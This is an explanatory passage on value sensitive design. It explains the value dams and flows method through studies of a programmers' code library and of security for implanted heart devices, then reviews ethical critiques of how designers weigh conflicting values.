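The balance between privacy and safety depends on who can declare an emergency. If a parent can do so at will, the teenager's privacy depends on the parent's restraint. If only the teenager can, the phone is no help when she is unconscious. A phone that detects emergencies automatically will sometimes be wrong, and each error reduces either privacy or safety. The design makes the trade-off smaller and less frequent but doesn't eliminate it.

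The findings on agreement need the most caution. The sample was small, just nine families who had all volunteered, and the participants were judging a phone that did not exist. In Friedman and Hendry's book, Czeskis and two co-authors note that these parents and teenagers presumably got on reasonably well. Families in serious conflict, where monitoring could do the most damage, might answer differently.

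Later researchers had families use a working app, CO-oPS, in which parents and teenagers could review the apps and permissions on each other's phones. According to *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (2025), both generations valued seeing this information. Users could also hide apps from each other, a feature meant to protect privacy, but some participants feared that it would undermine family trust. Although the app gave everyone the same powers, parents were more comfortable reviewing their teenagers' phones, while the teenagers were reluctant to review their parents'.

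## How to choose a design when not every party can be satisfied

After a team has identified its stakeholders and described the tensions between their values, it still has to decide what to build. Friedman and Hendry offer a method for narrowing the options, called value dams and flows, and several other approaches for cases that counting opinions cannot settle.

### Value dams and flows

Value dams and flows is a method from a 2007 study by Jessica Miller, Friedman and others. A design team lists its options, which may be technical features or rules for using the system, and asks stakeholders what they think of each one. The team then removes any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). From the rest, it favours those that many stakeholders find appealing (the flows).

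Removing value dams before considering value flows protects minorities. If 90 people like a feature and 10 find it unacceptable, the feature would easily win a simple vote, but under value dams and flows the team may discard it before considering how many people like it.

Friedman and Hendry report that researchers have set the threshold for a dam at about 7 to 10 per cent, and they call how to choose a suitable figure an open research question. They give no figure for a flow, which only has to appeal to "a good percentage" of stakeholders.

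The choice of threshold within that range can decide the outcome. In an invented example, a team asks 100 people about a doorbell camera that also records sound. Ninety-two are direct stakeholders who would own the camera, and eight are neighbours, indirect stakeholders whose conversations it would pick up. Only the eight neighbours, 8 per cent of those asked, strongly object. The team removes the sound recording if its threshold is 7 per cent but keeps it if the threshold is 10 per cent. Counting objections by group is much clearer, because it shows that none of the owners strongly object and all of the neighbours do.

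The result also depends on whom the team recruits. If it had asked 192 owners and the same eight neighbours, objectors would make up 4 per cent, and the recording would stay in the design under either threshold even though no neighbour had changed their mind. The team could instead apply the threshold within each group, but then one objector among eight neighbours (12.5 per cent) could block a feature for everyone.

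Sometimes every option is over the threshold, including leaving the product as it is. This would happen if 12 of the 100 people strongly objected to constant sound recording, a different 12 to recording only when someone rings the bell, and another 12 to a camera without sound, which is the model already on sale. The team would then have to invent another design, raise the threshold or decide on other grounds.

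Under this method, a strong objection also counts the same whatever the reason for it. If the newspaper in Friedman and Hendry's example had used the method, a few editors could have blocked a system that kept reporters' drafts private.

### A code library at a software company

Miller and her colleagues used the method to design a shared library of code and answers for programmers at a large software company. Hendry was not an author of this study or of the later one on heart devices. Friedman and Hendry, citing Jonathan Grudin's 1988 work, explain that a few people put a lot of effort into such systems and many others benefit. The systems often fail because contributors get too little in return and because designers neglect contributors' privacy and reputation.

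These concerns conflict. Anonymous posting lets a programmer ask a basic question without embarrassment, but it can hide who deserves credit for useful code.

The researchers surveyed stakeholders about technical features and management policies, then used value dams and flows to choose among them. The features included anonymous posts and public statistics on how often people used a contribution, and the policies included counting contributions in annual performance reviews. It made sense to ask about both together because a feature that exposes contributors may be more acceptable if their manager also rewards the work.

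They favoured the contributors because contributors carried most of the burden and got little of the benefit. Counting objections could not have produced this argument, which rests on fairness and incentives.

The unit that the library was designed for adopted it, and management then decided to release it across an organisation of more than 30,000 software engineers. This is good evidence that the design worked for the company, but weaker evidence for the value dams and flows method, because no other team designed a library for the same unit by a different method.

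### Security for implanted heart devices

Some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators communicate by radio, so doctors can adjust them without bringing equipment into the sterile area of an operating room. In 2008, researchers showed that someone with cheap, home-made equipment could read the patient's data from one model of defibrillator, change its settings or make it deliver a large shock. Stronger security would prevent this, but it could lock out hospital staff in an emergency, when a delay might kill the patient.

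In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning, Friedman and colleagues (2010) asked patients about eight systems for dealing with this tension. The paper reports on interviews with 13 patients of a Boston clinic, aged 41 to 80, nine with pacemakers and four with defibrillators. Each patient saw a mock-up of every system and said which ones they liked, disliked and would choose. Eleven patients gave usable ratings.

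| Security system | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password engraved on a medical alert bracelet | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Password tattooed as a visible barcode | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Barcode tattoo that shows only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks unauthorised access while worn | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same wristband, with a magnet alarm and automatic emergency calls | 5 | 3 | 3 |
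| The same wristband, with an extra function of the patient's choice | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that staff hold against the patient's body to gain access | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Two objectors among 11 people make up 18 per cent. Any threshold from 7 to 10 per cent rules out every design except the device held against the body, which only three patients liked. The test was also stricter than Friedman and Hendry's definition of a dam, because it relied on what patients said they disliked, and a dislike may be much weaker than a strong objection.

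Denning and colleagues therefore looked instead for a set of systems that would together give most patients something they liked. They began with the device held against the body and added the wristband with emergency features, which gave seven of the 11 patients an option they liked. Their third choice was the ultraviolet tattoo. It was unpopular overall, but the two patients who liked it liked neither of the first two systems. With all three on offer, nine patients had an option they liked, and the remaining two liked none of the eight systems.

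They did not choose the implant that detects emergencies, although fewer patients disliked it than disliked the tattoo. The implant tended to appeal to the same people as the device held against the body, so adding it would have satisfied few others.

The final set includes two systems that three of the 11 patients disliked, a share well above the usual threshold. This is reasonable because patients who dislike the tattoo can choose something else. Offering several designs would fail for the doorbell camera, because neighbours would have to live with the setting the owner chose. It works best when the person who chooses also bears most of the consequences.

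Even with heart devices, some of the consequences fall on people other than the patient. Denning and colleagues point out that emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had. Hospitals would need more equipment and training, and manufacturers would have to get each system through regulatory approval. Patients might also find the choice stressful. Denning and colleagues interviewed only patients, so their study cannot show whether paramedics would strongly object to three systems.

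The patients' reasons are more useful to a designer than the totals. Some patients disliked the implant that detects emergencies because it would grant access without telling them, which a sound or vibration could fix. A Jewish patient said that a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp, and no change to the barcode would resolve that objection. Both objections count equally towards a dam, but a team that knows the reasons can improve the implant's design before deciding whether to reject it.

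Patients' ratings also cannot establish that a system is safe. An accident could damage a tattoo, and some patients worried that hospital staff would lack an ultraviolet lamp or not know to look for the tattoo. Ten of 12 patients said they were not concerned that someone might change their device's settings without permission, but seven of nine agreed that something should be done to secure future devices, so leaving the devices as they were might have met objections too. Engineers need to set minimum requirements for security and emergency access before they ask patients to choose among the systems that meet them.

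Designers can also apply the value dams and flows method to a single type of data. Czeskis and colleagues used it in their study of teenagers' phones to identify when the phone should not collect certain data at all.

### Other ways to handle a tension

Changing the rules along with the technology, as Miller and her colleagues did, makes sense when rules or incentives cause much of the problem and the team can influence them. These rules can extend beyond one company. Friedman and Hendry describe an open-source system for mobile devices that used people's locations. Its developers had built in privacy protections, but anyone who adapted the code could remove them. The developers worked out what the protections required, and a legal team wrote those requirements into the software's licence. Later developers who used the code were then legally required to keep the protections, although a licence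 protects privacy only if someone is willing to enforce it.

Sometimes people agree on what to do but not on why. The biologist E. O. Wilson urged fundamentalist Christians, who believe that God made them stewards of living things, to join evolutionary biologists in preserving biodiversity. Friedman and Hendry apply the same idea to a home system that runs the dishwasher and water heater when demand for electricity is low. Someone who wants to save money and someone who wants to save energy can both accept the feature without settling which aim is better.

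This course suits a project in which people have conflicting reasons but want compatible features. Friedman and Hendry still want designers to learn the reasons, which can help them find features both sides will accept. Knowing the reasons also helps designers judge how long the agreement is likely to last. If a later version could cut bills only by using more electricity, the two users would want different things again.

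If a team has generated many ideas and none resolves the tension reasonably well, Friedman and Hendry suggest pausing. A better idea may turn up, or the technology or political situation may change. They advise using this strategy "with judgment and care". A pause leaves any existing harm in place, so it is easier to defend for a new product that nobody depends on than for a heart device that already has a security flaw.

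The last response in the *Glossary* is to accept a tension as unresolved after discussion. This makes sense when both sides have a serious claim and have to go on living together. Friedman and Hendry describe such a tension in the records of courts that tried crimes of genocide. Neighbours need to live together peaceably, and it may help if memories of the harm fade, but a society also needs to remember what happened so that it can prevent a repetition and answer people who deny it. Friedman and Hendry see no straightforward solution. Designers can still adjust what a system records, how prominent the records are, and who can find them and how easily, and they can change these settings as the society recovers.

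### Whose interests should prevail?

A team can try all of these options and still face a choice in which somebody loses. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design needs an ethical theory for such choices, and Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren later argued similarly. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) draws on their work to make two connected criticisms, that value sensitive design cannot morally justify trading one value against another and that designers let stakeholders' values lead the process without asking whether people ought to hold them.

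The second criticism concerns the naturalistic fallacy. *Ethics and Values in Design* (2021) explains that the fact that people hold certain values is not enough to justify them. Value dams and flows is open to this criticism because it turns opinions directly into decisions. Most of the heart patients were unconcerned about tampering, but that did not make it acceptable to leave their devices open to attack.

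Friedman and Hendry reply that such questions are important but do not present "insurmountable difficulty". Designers can combine value sensitive design with an ethical theory that suits the project. Mary Cummings used just war theory in designing the interface of a missile system. Aimee van Wynsberghe set criteria for care robots using care ethics, which focuses on the relationship between caregivers and the people they care for.

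Friedman and Hendry add that the approach is not morally neutral even without such a theory. In their view, designers who consider indirect stakeholders, list harms and benefits, and confront value tensions have to think about whose interests matter more, and this nudges them towards human well-being, dignity and justice. As *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, Friedman and Hendry avoid committing to a single moral theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement".

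The reply shows that value sensitive design is compatible with ethical theories, but it does not help a team choose between them. A designer who judges by consequences might accept an implant that silently opens access in an emergency because it could save lives, while one who puts consent first might reject it. They could disagree even if both had analysed the stakeholders carefully and considered every harm.

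Friedman and Hendry concede much of this elsewhere in the same book, writing that their account of stakeholders does not provide "a principled framework" for deciding whom to include or how to weigh their interests. They ask when the interests of an indirect stakeholder should override those of a direct one, but do not answer. They recommend combining evidence of what stakeholders consider important with reasoning about benefits and harms, which may draw on an ethical theory. They conclude that how to settle a tension is "ultimately the responsibility of the designer".

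The critics are therefore right that value sensitive design lacks a rule for weighing interests, but an ethical theory may not supply one either. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* (2022) describes van Wynsberghe's framework, which has four moral elements: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Designers adapt these to the place, the task, the people and the type of robot. The assumption seems to be that the framework and close attention to context will resolve any conflict, but the elements themselves can conflict. For example, a robot might lift a patient more safely than a nurse could, so competence would favour using the robot, but responsiveness would favour the nurse if the patient badly wants a person to do it. A theory would still help, because the designer would have to state a reason that others could examine and dispute.

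Some values may also have no common scale for weighing them. Researchers at a 2016 workshop in Leiden, which Friedman and Hendry helped to organise, raised this possibility and named value tensions as one of the field's grand challenges. They asked whether value sensitive design needs an ethical theory to resolve such tensions and, if so, who should bring in the expertise and when.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has examined several methods for handling conflicting values, including cost-benefit analysis, minimum thresholds and technical innovation. His threshold is a minimum level of a value that every acceptable design must reach, whereas in the value dams and flows method, a dam depends on how many people object. A minimum level can protect a group too small to create a dam, provided that someone can justify the level.

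Van de Poel also devised the values hierarchy, which Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024) recommend for students in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*. Students translate each value into norms and each norm into design requirements. For a heart device, security might become the norm that no stranger can change the settings, and safety the norm that any hospital can do so in an emergency. Requiring staff to touch the patient to gain access would largely meet both norms. The hierarchy cannot rank security against safety, but it can show a team when a ranking is unnecessary because one requirement serves both.

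When a team does have to rank them, leaving the decision to the designer is a practical problem because the designer often works for one of the parties. *Ethics and Values in Design* reviews the work of Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer, who proposed giving design teams a values advocate to identify values and deliberately build them into the technology. An advocate could argue for the neighbours of a doorbell camera's owner, but would need some independence from the company that sells the camera.
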